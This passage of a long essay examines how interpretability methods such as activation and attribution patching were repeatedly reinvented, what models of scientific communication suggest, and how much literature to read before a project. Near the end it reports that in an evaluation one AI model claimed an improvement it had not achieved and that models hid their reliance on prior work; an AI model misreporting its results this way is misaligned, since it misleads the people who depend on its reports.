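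Meng and colleagues compared causal tracing with integrated gradients and found causal tracing more informative. Olah wanted to set circuits research apart from saliency methods, many of which use gradients. But Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic researchers have since returned to gradients.

The formula for attribution patching is much older than patching. In 1988 Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky wanted to shrink networks by removing the least useful units. They imagined multiplying each unit's output h by a gate a, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 when the unit is removed. They then estimated the effect of removal from the slope of the error E at a = 1. By the chain rule, this slope is h · ∂E/∂h, so removing the unit should change the error by about

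(0 − h) · ∂E/∂h.

This is attribution patching with zero as the new activation and the error as the score. Mozer and Smolensky also faced a problem similar to saturation. The slopes of the usual squared error shrink towards zero once a network performs well, so they used a different measure of error to judge the units. Smolensky also defined superposition, two years later.

Pavlo Molchanov and colleagues derived the same product in 2016 to prune image networks. In 2019, the year before the first patching papers, Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig used it to rank attention heads in language-processing networks, and found that they could remove many heads with little loss.

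Patching took a lot of computation in both of those papers. Vig and colleagues added neurons in groups of 96 to reduce this. Geiger and colleagues tried random swaps at 36 locations, then tested only the most promising one fully. The pruning formula could have helped both teams choose where to look, though Geiger and colleagues would still have needed real swaps to compare BERT's answers with the algorithm's. Researchers took nearly three more years to connect the formula to patching, and those in NLP were no faster than those in alignment.

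### Are circuits only compressed networks?

The link with pruning also supports one of Casper's criticisms. Casper considered causal scrubbing a promising way to test explanations, but objected to finding them by using gradients or deletions to see which parts of a network can be removed. Casper saw this as a form of compression. Even if the smaller network still performs the task, the original may have performed it differently.

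Casper's example was a 2020 study in which Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues searched a large image network with random weights for connections to delete, without training the remaining weights. The remaining network matched the accuracy of a smaller, fully trained one. The search had in effect trained the network by deletion, so the surviving parts did not show how the original worked.

When a reader asked why such a subnetwork should not generalise, Casper replied that it might. The point was that a subnetwork may do something in isolation that it doesn't do inside the whole network.

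Patching is less open to this objection than pruning, because the patched activations come from real runs and the rest of the network stays in place. But the risk returns when researchers use patching scores to select a circuit and then judge it by running it alone. Wang and colleagues had tried to guard against this with three tests: whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether it includes everything the model uses for the task, and whether every part is necessary. They found that a simpler circuit could pass the performance test and still leave out important parts. Their own circuit did better but failed the hardest tests.

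A network with random weights is a useful control here too. If a search finds an equally small and accurate circuit in the random network, the result is mostly due to the search rather than to what the trained network learned. Vig and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a randomly weighted version and showed that the effects they found depended on training, although they measured the effects of individual heads and did not extract a circuit that could run alone.

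### A common theory and a common benchmark

The separate lines of work have since moved closer together. In *The quest for the right mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) organise the field around the terms that Vig and colleagues had introduced to it. They treat neurons, heads and learned features as different kinds of mediator, and ask which suits which purpose. Their team included Belinkov and David Bau, who also co-wrote the causal tracing paper. But the team also reports that most studies still rely on their own evaluations and share no theory.

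Geiger's group had meanwhile developed the interchange intervention into a general theory. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. In the 2020 example, reversing the relation between "dancing" and "moving" in the algorithm should have the same effect as swapping an activation in BERT.

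In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues show that mediation analysis is a special case of causal abstraction. A component carries the whole effect of a change in the input if its indirect effect equals the total effect. In their framework, path patching is a series of swaps, some of which use values produced by earlier swaps. Causal scrubbing uses the explanation only to choose which inputs to draw activations from. It fails to reject explanations in which every part records everything about the input because it never intervenes on the explanation itself.

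They also document confusion over what "activation patching" means. Some researchers use it only for swapping activations between two inputs, some also include setting an activation to zero or an average, and others include almost any change. They propose keeping the broad sense and calling the swap an "interchange intervention".

This theory has also produced a new method, so it does more than rename the many it covers. If a network spreads a variable over many neurons, swapping single neurons will miss it. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns which directions to swap so that the network's answers match those of a proposed algorithm. It needs that algorithm to start from, so it cannot find variables that nobody has proposed.

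In 2025 a team that included Aaron Mueller, Geiger, Belinkov and Sarah Wiegreffe published MIB, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. Its two parts address questions close to those behind the two papers of April 2020. The first tests methods for finding which parts of a network carry out a task, and the second tests methods for finding where a network stores a variable from a given algorithm. In the first, the best methods included some related to attribution patching. In the second, distributed alignment search did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the network's ordinary units.

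The researchers are also more closely connected now. Chan, Geiger and Nanda are all listed as organisers of a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Geiger now teaches mediation, abstraction and steering together, in lecture slides titled *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

### Did the parallel work pay off?

The different versions were worth having because no single one answered all four questions researchers needed to answer: how much a component matters, whether a network follows a given algorithm, which connections carry an effect, and whether a whole explanation holds up. Disagreements between versions also showed that the choice of corrupted run and score affects the result. Researchers might have taken longer to notice this with only one procedure.

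However, most of this variety came from people who knew the earlier work. Meng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both started from mediation analysis, and the causal scrubbing team knew Geiger's papers. These are the informed teams needed for the counterfactual comparison, and knowing the literature did not stop them from changing the method.

Geiger and colleagues made the clearest independent invention, which wasted little effort because the two papers came out almost together. Working independently may also have gained them little. They wanted to compare a network with an algorithm, an aim they took from earlier work on probing and the theory of causation, and they would probably have asked the same question if they had read about mediation analysis at the outset.

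The split vocabulary and lost credit caused modest but lasting problems. Newcomers learned an incomplete history, and several researchers had to work out how methods with different names were related. A shared method also has practical advantages. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of how language models handle different languages, names wide adoption as the main advantage of path patching, because it lets researchers check their results against earlier ones.

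Of these oversights, missing the pruning formula probably delayed research the most. Attribution patching made it practical to search models too large to patch one component at a time, and related methods now do well on the benchmark. Someone who knew both literatures could have proposed attribution patching in 2020. It would have needed the corrections for saturation, but researchers could have started on those earlier too.

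## Whether ignorance of a field frees researchers from its assumptions

Reading more widely would have helped with the pruning formula, but reading can also hold researchers back. People who study a field learn which ideas its members consider promising and which they have given up on, and they may never look at the abandoned ones. A newcomer may try something that an insider would have dismissed. Rediscovery can then pass the counterfactual test, because the informed team's reading would have led it to do worse.

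This argument combines the claim that a field makes more progress when its members try different approaches with the claim that they need to be ignorant of earlier work to do that. Variety could be valuable even if ignorance is a poor way to get it, since people who know an existing approach can still depart from it, as the causal scrubbing team did with Geiger's.

### When a group shares its results too quickly

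In 1954 a doctor named Palmer looked for bacteria in the stomachs of about 1,000 patients and found none. Nearly everyone then rejected the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. The idea was right, but Palmer's method could not detect the bacterium responsible. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, went on treating ulcers with antibiotics, and the authorities fined him for it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman later argued that medicine might have avoided the mistake if Palmer's result had spread more slowly, or if a few doctors had been more stubborn.

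Zollman had published a computer model of this problem in 2007. In it, a group of researchers compares two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, those who think B is probably better try it 1,000 times, and the rest use A. They all then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of their contacts. In a fully connected group, everyone sees all the results, while in a ring, each researcher sees only their own and those of two neighbours.

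If B works in k of n trials, the odds that it is the better treatment are multiplied by

(0.501/0.499)^(2k − n).

Suppose one researcher tries B 1,000 times and it works only 480 times. A result this poor or worse happens in about one round in ten even though B is better. It multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.85, so a colleague who was 52% confident in B and sees only this result falls to 48% and switches to A. If everybody switches, nobody collects more data on B, and the group never discovers its mistake. In a ring, only two neighbours see the unlucky result, so somebody else is more likely to keep trying B. Zollman found that rings took longer to agree but more often agreed on the better treatment.

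Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner reran the model under a wider range of conditions for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), with at least 10,000 runs for each. In groups of six, the ring's advantage fell to about 2 percentage points when B worked 51% of the time and effectively disappeared at 53%. At 53%, an average round of 1,000 trials multiplies the odds that B is better by more than 1,000, so a little bad luck seldom matters.

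The advantage also shrank when each researcher ran more trials per round and when groups were large. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the rings chose the better treatment 100% of the time and the fully connected groups 99.12% of the time. The fully connected groups took an average of 20 rounds to agree, while the rings took 1,977.

Sharing less helps in this model only when a small group with little data must choose between options that barely differ. Interpretability research may have looked like that in its early years, with few people and no agreed way to tell which methods worked. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn against using the model to advise a real field. Researchers could tell whether to share less only if they already knew how much better one theory is than another, which is what they are trying to find out.

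Across the different versions of the model, groups do better if their members disagree for a while, because this keeps them from dropping a good idea too early. Isolation is only one way to prolong disagreement. In a related model from 2015, Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman let researchers sometimes try the option they thought was worse. Rings did better than fully connected groups when researchers seldom did this, but worse when they did it often. The problem in the original model was therefore that everyone always acted on their favourite theory, and Rosenstock and colleagues recommend changing that before cutting off communication. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) discusses other ways to get variety without isolation, such as having funders spread projects over different topics.

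The researchers in these models also know about both treatments from the start. They lack some of their colleagues' latest results, which is different from never having read the literature.

### Programmers who could see each other's code

Researchers have to come up with options as well as choose between them. Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, describes an experiment in which groups searched for the best solution to a problem. At least one member found the best solution in 44.1% of trials when members could not communicate, and in 33.3% when they could communicate fully. But the average member did worse without communication, because nobody else benefited when one person found the answer.

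Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, studied a task closer to research. They recruited 733 people through TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, and gave them two weeks to write a program for a problem from Harvard Medical School. The program had to identify which gene segments had combined to form each of 100,000 genetic sequences, and its score depended on speed and accuracy.

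Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the participants into three groups of similar skill. In one group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In another, everyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it. The third group worked separately for the first week and shared everything in the second. Three experts then classified the programs by which of ten basic techniques they combined, and counted each combination as one approach.

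| | No sharing | Sharing in second week | Sharing throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

The group that could not share tried the most approaches, but the group that shared throughout wrote the best program. Its members could see which approaches were failing and avoid them. When Boudreau and Lakhani ranked all the approaches by the best score anyone had achieved with them, every program from the group that shared throughout used an approach from the top half.

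Sharing reduced variety partly because it reduced effort. Members of the sharing group submitted fewer programs each and reported working 10.0 hours on average, against 14.1 in the group without sharing. They tried more approaches per submission (about one for every five, against one for every twelve). However, their submissions were more concentrated in a few approaches, and each person tried slightly fewer approaches (1.67 against 1.96), so there was probably some real convergence as well.

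Each condition had only one group, so luck may explain some of the differences. The groups also had different incentives, because in the group that shared throughout, half the prize money went to people whose earlier code the winners had used. Boudreau and Lakhani caution that sharing will not always produce the best result. If the best early approach to a problem leads to a dead end, a group that shares everything could get stuck there.

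The group that began sharing in the second week tried almost as many approaches as the group that never shared, and it had the highest median score. Apparently, a week of independent work was enough to produce most of the variety, and sharing afterwards did not eliminate it.

Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment is evidence about the effect of seeing competitors' unfinished work. It did not vary what participants knew about published methods for comparing genetic sequences, which go back to at least 1990, so it doesn't show that someone who had never read about the subject would have had better ideas.

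### Newcomers after a star scientist's death

Evidence from biomedical research is closer to the situation of alignment researchers who enter an established field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a scientific subfield when one of its leaders dies. From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, it studies the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61.

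They defined each scientist's subfields by taking the papers from the last five years of the scientist's life and finding others on similar topics, using an algorithm based on keywords and the words in titles and abstracts. The algorithm ignored citations and collaborations, so a newcomer's paper could count as part of a subfield even if its author had no connection to anyone there. They then compared these subfields with similar ones whose leaders had not died.

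After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and other people published more. Azoulay and colleagues put the increase at 8.6% on average in an earlier version of the paper. Much of the increase came from people who had previously worked in other fields. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. The National Bureau of Economic Research adds in its summary of the study (2016) that newcomers often worked on the field's mainstream questions using ideas from elsewhere.

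This supports the claim that outsiders can contribute something insiders do not, but it gives much less support to the idea that ignorance makes them useful. Azoulay and colleagues found that the leading scientists, while alive, did not seem to use their influence over grants and journals to keep people out. The prospect of challenging them was apparently enough to discourage outsiders. But outsiders had to know about these scientists' work to be discouraged by it, so at least some of the newcomers probably knew the field's main ideas before they entered it, and contributed knowledge of another field.

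Azoulay and colleagues found that fewer outsiders entered a subfield after a scientist's death if it had formed around a narrow set of ideas or a close group of collaborators, or if the scientist's colleagues had influence over funding or publication. They advise against applying their findings to fields that are organised differently, and interpretability is much younger than most of biomedicine. If the findings do carry over, a neuroscientist who enters interpretability is valuable for knowing neuroscience, and would not obviously lose anything by also reading the papers on probing.

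### The break with saliency maps

The Circuits work on image networks is the clearest case in alignment research of a group rejecting a field's assumptions. When it began in 2020, most machine learning researchers who thought about interpretability had in mind saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels. The Circuits researchers instead tried to work out what individual neurons and the connections between them computed. Image research dominated the whole subject at the time. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention that, at a leading 2020 conference, more than three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any of the main language processing conferences.

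Researchers could develop mechanistic interpretability while knowing about saliency maps. Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" to set the work apart from saliency methods, so he almost certainly knew about them. Researchers had been publishing criticisms of saliency maps since at least 2016, and someone who had read those criticisms had a better reason to try another approach than someone who had never heard of saliency maps.

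The same people were less familiar with NLP interpretability, so their move to language models in 2021 is a better test of whether ignorance frees researchers from a field's assumptions. If it does, the newcomers should have developed different methods, but for the most part they did not. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the newcomers' goals and methods for language models as a direct continuation of the existing field. The two communities even repeated the same debates, such as whether a correlation between an activation and a property is enough or researchers must also show cause and effect.

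The newcomers paid more attention to how networks change during training and how components work together, while NLP researchers made more use of linguistics and formal language theory. These differences probably came more from what each group had studied than from ignorance of other work.

The work on induction heads is the best candidate for a case where ignorance helped. In 2019 several NLP researchers published papers questioning whether attention could explain a model's behaviour, and a newcomer who had read them might have decided that attention heads were a poor subject. But other NLP researchers kept studying heads, including Vig and colleagues, who measured their causal effects in 2020. Someone who read the literature would have found a way to respond to the criticism as well as the criticism itself, and would not necessarily have been put off.

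### Finite Factored Sets

Finite Factored Sets is a theory of causes and time that Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in 2021. It starts from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, which represents a situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A researcher using Pearl's theory normally begins with a list of variables and tries to determine which arrows connect them. Garrabrant wanted a theory that did not need the list in advance.

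Suppose someone sends messages over a noisy line, each a single 0 or 1. The digit sent is a 1 in 80% of messages, and the line flips 10% of digits at random. An observer has a large table with one column for the digit at each end of the line, but does not know which end sent the messages. The two columns are correlated, and in Pearl's standard approach a causal arrow in either direction would explain the correlation.

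Garrabrant's approach also uses variables constructed from the columns, such as whether the two digits differ. They differ in 10% of messages whether the sender chose 0 or 1, but in only 2.7% of messages that arrive as a 1 and 31% of those that arrive as a 0. So whether the line flipped the digit is independent of the digit sent but not of the digit received. The natural explanation is that the sent digit and the flip are independent and together determine the received digit. In the theory's terms, the sent digit comes before the received one because it depends on only part of what determines the received digit.

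A reader of Casper's 2023 post said that Garrabrant's work on Finite Factored Sets seemed to be reinventing causal representation learning, an academic field that tries to find suitable causal variables in raw data such as images. The reader cited a 2021 survey by Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues. When another reader asked where the survey covered anything like Garrabrant's theory, the first reader replied that the two were distinct approaches to the same question. But the first reader thought that people working on Finite Factored Sets were unlikely to produce anything new unless they knew the literature, and had seen no sign in their posts that they did.

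A defender of the theory replied that it was more an extension of Pearl's approach than a distinct one, and that Garrabrant knew Pearl's approach and had deliberately built on it. The defender added that the survey described the problem of finding the right variables but did not solve it.

The critic and the defender were talking about different literatures. Garrabrant certainly knew Pearl's theory. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, opens with questions about how the new theory relates to Pearl's and what is good about it. It is less clear whether Garrabrant also knew the research on causal representation learning. The new theory dropped Pearl's assumption that the variables are given, and Garrabrant knew Pearl's work well enough to notice that assumption. Ignorance of causal representation learning may also have helped, but nobody has shown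 how.

### Refine

Conjecture, the company behind the first alignment report on sparse autoencoders, set out to produce new approaches. In 2022 it ran Refine, a three-month paid programme in London for people who wanted to start their own lines of conceptual alignment research. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* told applicants without the usual background that they did not need to have mastered mathematics and philosophy, because much good conceptual work used only the basics, and that they could learn the machine learning they needed as they went.

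Adam Shimi, who ran the programme, wanted participants to develop research agendas radically different from existing ones. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, published that November, Shimi judged that none of the five had done so. Two were pursuing their own ideas, which were fairly close to established approaches. One was still working on an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before doing alignment research.

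Shimi gave several reasons. Conjecture had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping movements that much of the alignment community comes from. The applicants were therefore alike in many ways and unlikely to include a linguist or a sociologist. Shimi also thought the programme should have begun by looking for holes in existing models of alignment and giving participants "a sweeping tour of the state of the art". Shimi believed participants needed to know more about existing work to produce something worthwhile quickly.

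Refine is weak evidence about ignorance in general. It had only five participants, some of whom already worked on alignment, and no comparison group, and Shimi assessed the participants a few weeks after it ended. All five said the programme had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done, and together they published about 25 posts on the AI Alignment Forum. Refine does show, however, that people can be new to a field and still share its assumptions. The participants could have absorbed the community's way of thinking from its websites long before they learned much about its research.

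Conjecture did not run a second group. Shimi had also come to doubt the goal itself, because recruiting people to find new directions leaves someone else to answer the hard question of which directions would help.

### Correlated bets

An isolated group soon develops its own assumptions. If its members share them, their projects will tend to fail together, which defeats the purpose of having many projects.

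Suppose that ten teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem. If their chances are unrelated, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, each team has a 50% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each team still has a 10% chance, but the probability that at least one succeeds is only

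0.2 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 20%.

If the teams instead form two groups of five, each relying on a different assumption with a 20% chance of being true, the figure is 35%. So a separate community can help even if its members all think alike, as long as their assumptions differ from those of the community they avoid. This is probably the best argument for letting alignment researchers work in isolation. But most of the possible gain comes from variety within each group, which isolation does not create.

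Transformer's article on insularity gives several reasons to expect little variety among AI safety researchers. Many depend on the same few funders. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Many researchers also live in the same few cities and have close friends or partners in the field. The article concludes that their work is concentrated in a few areas instead of spread across many. It quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders.

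Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder, which makes the criticism a little more credible. But the article describes conditions that could lead to correlated bets and does not measure how correlated the bets are. It also acknowledges that a close community can work faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the quickest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

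Some people inside the field share this worry. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the research organisation FAR.AI asked people in AI safety what mistakes the movement had made. There was no consensus, but excessive insularity and too little independent thought were among the most common answers. Mechanistic interpretability was among the research directions that most excited the respondents.

The closest thing to a measurement is Casper's count of the topics in a survey. The safety community had contributed much to only four of the 21 topics, and only one was about circuits, the community's most popular approach. Casper wanted safety researchers to read outside work partly so that fewer of them would bet on the same approaches. One neglected option was to design networks to be easier to understand, for example by building them from separate modules or removing unneeded connections. Many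 of these techniques were simple to use, but safety researchers had seldom combined them with their own methods.

The count is suggestive, but it depends on how Casper and his coauthors divided the subject, and a small community could not have worked on all 21 topics. Concentrating on four might have been sensible if they were the right four. The figures would indicate a problem only if the community chose its topics because of a shared, untested assumption.

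Alignment researchers seem to have developed at least one shared assumption of their own, that individual neurons are mostly uninterpretable. It came from their own early work rather than from reading another field too closely, and it led many of them towards sparse autoencoders at about the same time. Cammarata, who challenged it, was not an outsider and had worked on the Circuits articles.

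## How much to read before starting a project

A team can estimate in advance whether it is worth looking for earlier work. Let p be the chance that usable earlier work exists, and s the chance that a search finds it if it does. Let C be the work that finding it would save, V the value of the independent attempt the team would then give up, and R the cost of the search, all in weeks. A search is worth making when

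p × s × (C − V) > R.

V includes any evidence the attempt would have added and the practice the team would have gained. Suppose p is 0.4, s is 0.6, C is 8 weeks and V is 3 weeks. The left side is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.2, so the team can justify up to 1.2 weeks of searching, or six working days.

Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that earlier work exists, and that finding it would save the team five weeks. A search certain to find any such work would save an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 weeks, or ten working days, so that is the most time the team should spend searching. It should usually stop sooner, because each day tends to find less than the one before. If s is the chance that the search finds earlier work when it exists, another day saves more time than it takes only if it raises s by more than roughly 0.1. If the first day brings s to 0.4, the second to 0.55 and the third to 0.6, the team should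 stop after two.

A failed search is also informative. With the original numbers, it lowers the chance that earlier work exists from 40% to 21%.

The rule is only as accurate as its inputs, which most teams will have to guess. It also counts only the team's own time. If other people are likely to build on the result, C should include the time they would lose to a missing comparison, which can be much more than the team would lose.

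### When the earlier work uses other words

Suppose a researcher finds an existing paper 80% of the time when they know the term its authors used, and 10% of the time otherwise. If q is the chance that they know the term, then

s = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q).

Someone inside the field might have a q of 0.7, which makes s about 0.6. For an outsider with a q of 0.2, s is 0.24. The rule justifies only about half a week of searching for the outsider, and a failed search still leaves a 34% chance that the work exists. The people most likely to repeat existing work therefore get the least from an ordinary search.

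They would do better to raise s first. Raising it from 0.24 to 0.6 is worth 0.4 × 0.36 × 5 = 0.72 weeks, or about three and a half days, and asking someone in the neighbouring field what they call the idea may take an hour. Searching for a description of the procedure also helps. "Copying a hidden state from one input's run into another's" covers both activation patching and interchange interventions, while a search for either name alone may miss papers that use the other. Finding earlier work on attribution patching meant looking for the formula, because the pruning papers that contained it were about a different task.

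### Advice to new interpretability researchers

In the 2023 post that accused the safety community of reinvention, Casper reported often hearing people in the community tell junior researchers to start projects rather than concentrate on reading. Casper agreed that nothing replaces project experience, but thought that people who ignored outside work would become insular and develop blind spots.

Neel Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, mixing papers with coding, and then learn by doing research. Nanda says academic types often make the mistake of reading for months before writing any code. For the next two to four weeks, newcomers should do practice projects of one to five days each, without worrying about whether the results are new. The guide says "Don't reinvent the wheel" only about the more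 serious projects that follow. Before starting those, newcomers should check for existing work, and Nanda says they have much less of an excuse not to now that language models can do literature reviews.

The rule supports this order. The value of a three-day exercise is almost entirely practice, so V is close to C and a search would add little. Practice is a smaller part of the value of an eight-week project meant for publication, so a search becomes worthwhile.

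Nanda also gives reasons to be careful with what a search finds. Many papers are misleading or wrong, so earlier work is less likely to be usable. The field has fads, and newcomers who catch up through published papers often start on a line of work that experienced researchers have left. Nanda's most recent example is small improvements to sparse autoencoders.

Casper's objection still has some force, because the guide mostly introduces newcomers to their own community. Nanda says many of its links are to Nanda's own work, which Nanda knows best. A companion reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, is for people with limited time and does not aim to be comprehensive. Someone who learns the subject this way will know the newer community's terms but may still have a low s for work in NLP or neuroscience.

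Wider reading would help with that, but no single project can justify much of it. A month of reading is longer than the 1.2 weeks in the example. Spread over ten similar projects, though, it comes to two days each and raises s for all of them. People who intend to stay in the field therefore have a reason to read more widely than their current project requires.

### Reading first, trying first, or doing both at once

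Reading first saves the most work if it finds something, but the team then loses the whole value of an independent attempt, V. It can keep part of V by trying for a week before it searches. In the example, where V is worth three weeks of work, a successful search saves eight weeks if the team reads first, for a net saving of five. If the team searches after a week, it saves seven. If it has gained two weeks' worth of V by then, it loses only one, and the net saving is six weeks. If it has gained only half a week's worth, the net saving is four and a half weeks, and reading first would have been better.

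Starting with a short attempt is better than reading first when the attempt produces most of its value early. This is plausible when the team wants a fresh approach, since a week of separate work produced most of the variety in Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest. It is less plausible when the team wants to check an earlier result, because the value then comes from finishing the experiment. A first attempt also shows the team which difficulties and quantities matter, so they know better what to search for.

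If two people are working on a project, one can read the literature while the other attempts the problem. The reader doesn't share any findings until an agreed date, unless the attempt is about to use up something expensive. This keeps the attempt independent without delaying the search, but if the reader finds a complete answer on the first day, the other person's work until the agreed date may be wasted. For an eight-week project, waiting a week is probably a sensible limit. The reader can also look for standard baselines and controls, which the team will need even if nobody has tried its idea before.

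### Searching with language models

AI has made searching the literature much easier, and the clearest evidence comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) reports that two mathematicians asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for published solutions to every problem the site listed as open. It found solutions to ten and notable partial progress on ten more. These were hard cases for a search, because "open" on the site meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had already looked for a solution and found none.

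Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite. GPT-5 found the solution on its first attempt from a screenshot of the problem's web page. Problem 515 concerns an integral of a function along a path. The paper that solves it proves a more general result about subharmonic functions and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, so a search for the problem's terms would probably have missed it. The solution to problem 1043 was a side comment between two theorems, and it relied on an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.

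If a search takes an hour, R is 0.025 weeks. With the other numbers unchanged, searching is worthwhile if the chance that earlier work exists is above 0.8%, as it is for nearly all eight-week projects.

However, these ten successes don't show how many solutions the search missed. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) later ran a Google DeepMind research agent on the 700 problems still listed as open in December 2025 and found eight more with solutions in the literature. If all eight were on the list when GPT-5 searched it, GPT-5 had found at most 10 of 18, so s would be no higher than 0.56.

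The hour is also optimistic because somebody has to check the results. For Feng and colleagues, the longest and hardest step was finding out whether solutions were already published and whether they answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. They at first counted nine new solutions by the agent, but more checking and advice from outside experts left them with five, and they thought it quite possible that people had found those before too. Bubeck and colleagues saw no invented references in the Erdős searches, but in a problem about error-correcting codes, GPT-5 cited a nonexistent answer on a question-and-answer website.

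Mathematicians now also post failed searches on Bloom's site. Bubeck and colleagues call such a search a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in print. Interpretability researchers could do the same and list the terms and tools they used, so that a reader who knows another term can see what the search left out. They should expect less from each search, though, because an idea such as "the network stores this feature as a direction" has many possible wordings and no agreed test of whether two versions are the same, whereas a mathematician can give the model an exact statement to match.

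### AI-written proposals that repeat published work

The same models can also add to the duplication. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts looked for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals and papers. They concluded that 18 copied an existing method or borrowed heavily from a few papers without credit. The original researchers confirmed this for 12 of the 50 (24%). One proposal's "resonance graph" corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" of an existing paper, which reviewers in an earlier study had not noticed.

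Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism, which may have made them too ready to see it. In four cases, the source papers' authors lowered the score by two points or more. The confirmed figure already accounts for this. The proposals came from 2024 models, so the rate may be quite different for current ones.

A second experiment tested finding a source separately from recognising it. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as new proposals that disguised their origins. GPT-4o recognised the copying 89% of the time when shown a proposal next to its source, and 68.5% of the time when it had to find the source with an academic search engine. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 88.8% and 51.3%. Dividing each model's second figure by its first suggests that the search found the right paper about 77% of the time for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude. Both tests were easier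 than checking real proposals, because each test proposal had a single source. On a smaller sample, the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin detected no copying.

A researcher should therefore start with a higher p for an idea from a language model than for one of their own. The idea may come from the model's training data, and the model may have changed the wording, which also lowers s.

### How easily machines rediscover things

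The rule would also change if AI could rediscover results quickly, since a search saves little time when a model can redo the work in an afternoon. This has already happened for some mathematics. Bubeck and colleagues gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on gradient descent, which proved a result for step sizes up to 1/L, where L is a property of the function being minimised. A second version, which the model had not seen, extended the result to 1.75/L, the best possible bound. GPT-5 Pro reached 1.5/L in under 18 minutes with a different proof. Bubeck and colleagues thought this would have taken most experts a few days.

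Machine learning methods have been harder. The research group Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could match a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, without seeing the recent paper that described it. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that, after an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain, apparently by copying older methods it knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one in its write-up. Both models barely acknowledged existing work in their write-ups, even where their reasoning showed that they had built on it.

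Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better, but still fell short of its result. Finding a precedent therefore saves only part of the effort of a project, because someone still has to make the method work. C should count only the effort that reading saves.

Another test had a very different result. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models tried to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible, again without internet access. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Most of the difference between the two tests is probably because this one rewarded combining many small improvements, each quick to test, whereas Epoch AI's compared the models with one specific invention.

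Prime Intellect had removed internet access partly because agents in earlier experiments had few new ideas, perhaps because they concentrated too much on existing proposals. But without internet access, the models mostly found the same winning ideas, all similar to published ones. Cutting a model off from the literature doesn't remove what it learned in training. Agreement between models on a method is therefore weak evidence of independent discovery, so V is usually lower when an AI makes the attempt than when an uninformed person does.

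### When a precedent turns up late

Some earlier work will turn up after the project is finished, however good the search was. The team should cite it, compare the two, and state what differs. For an interpretability method, that means running both versions on the same network and inputs. If they give the same numbers, the team should adopt the older name. If they don't, the team should explain in the paper which change in the procedure causes the difference and what that change is good for.

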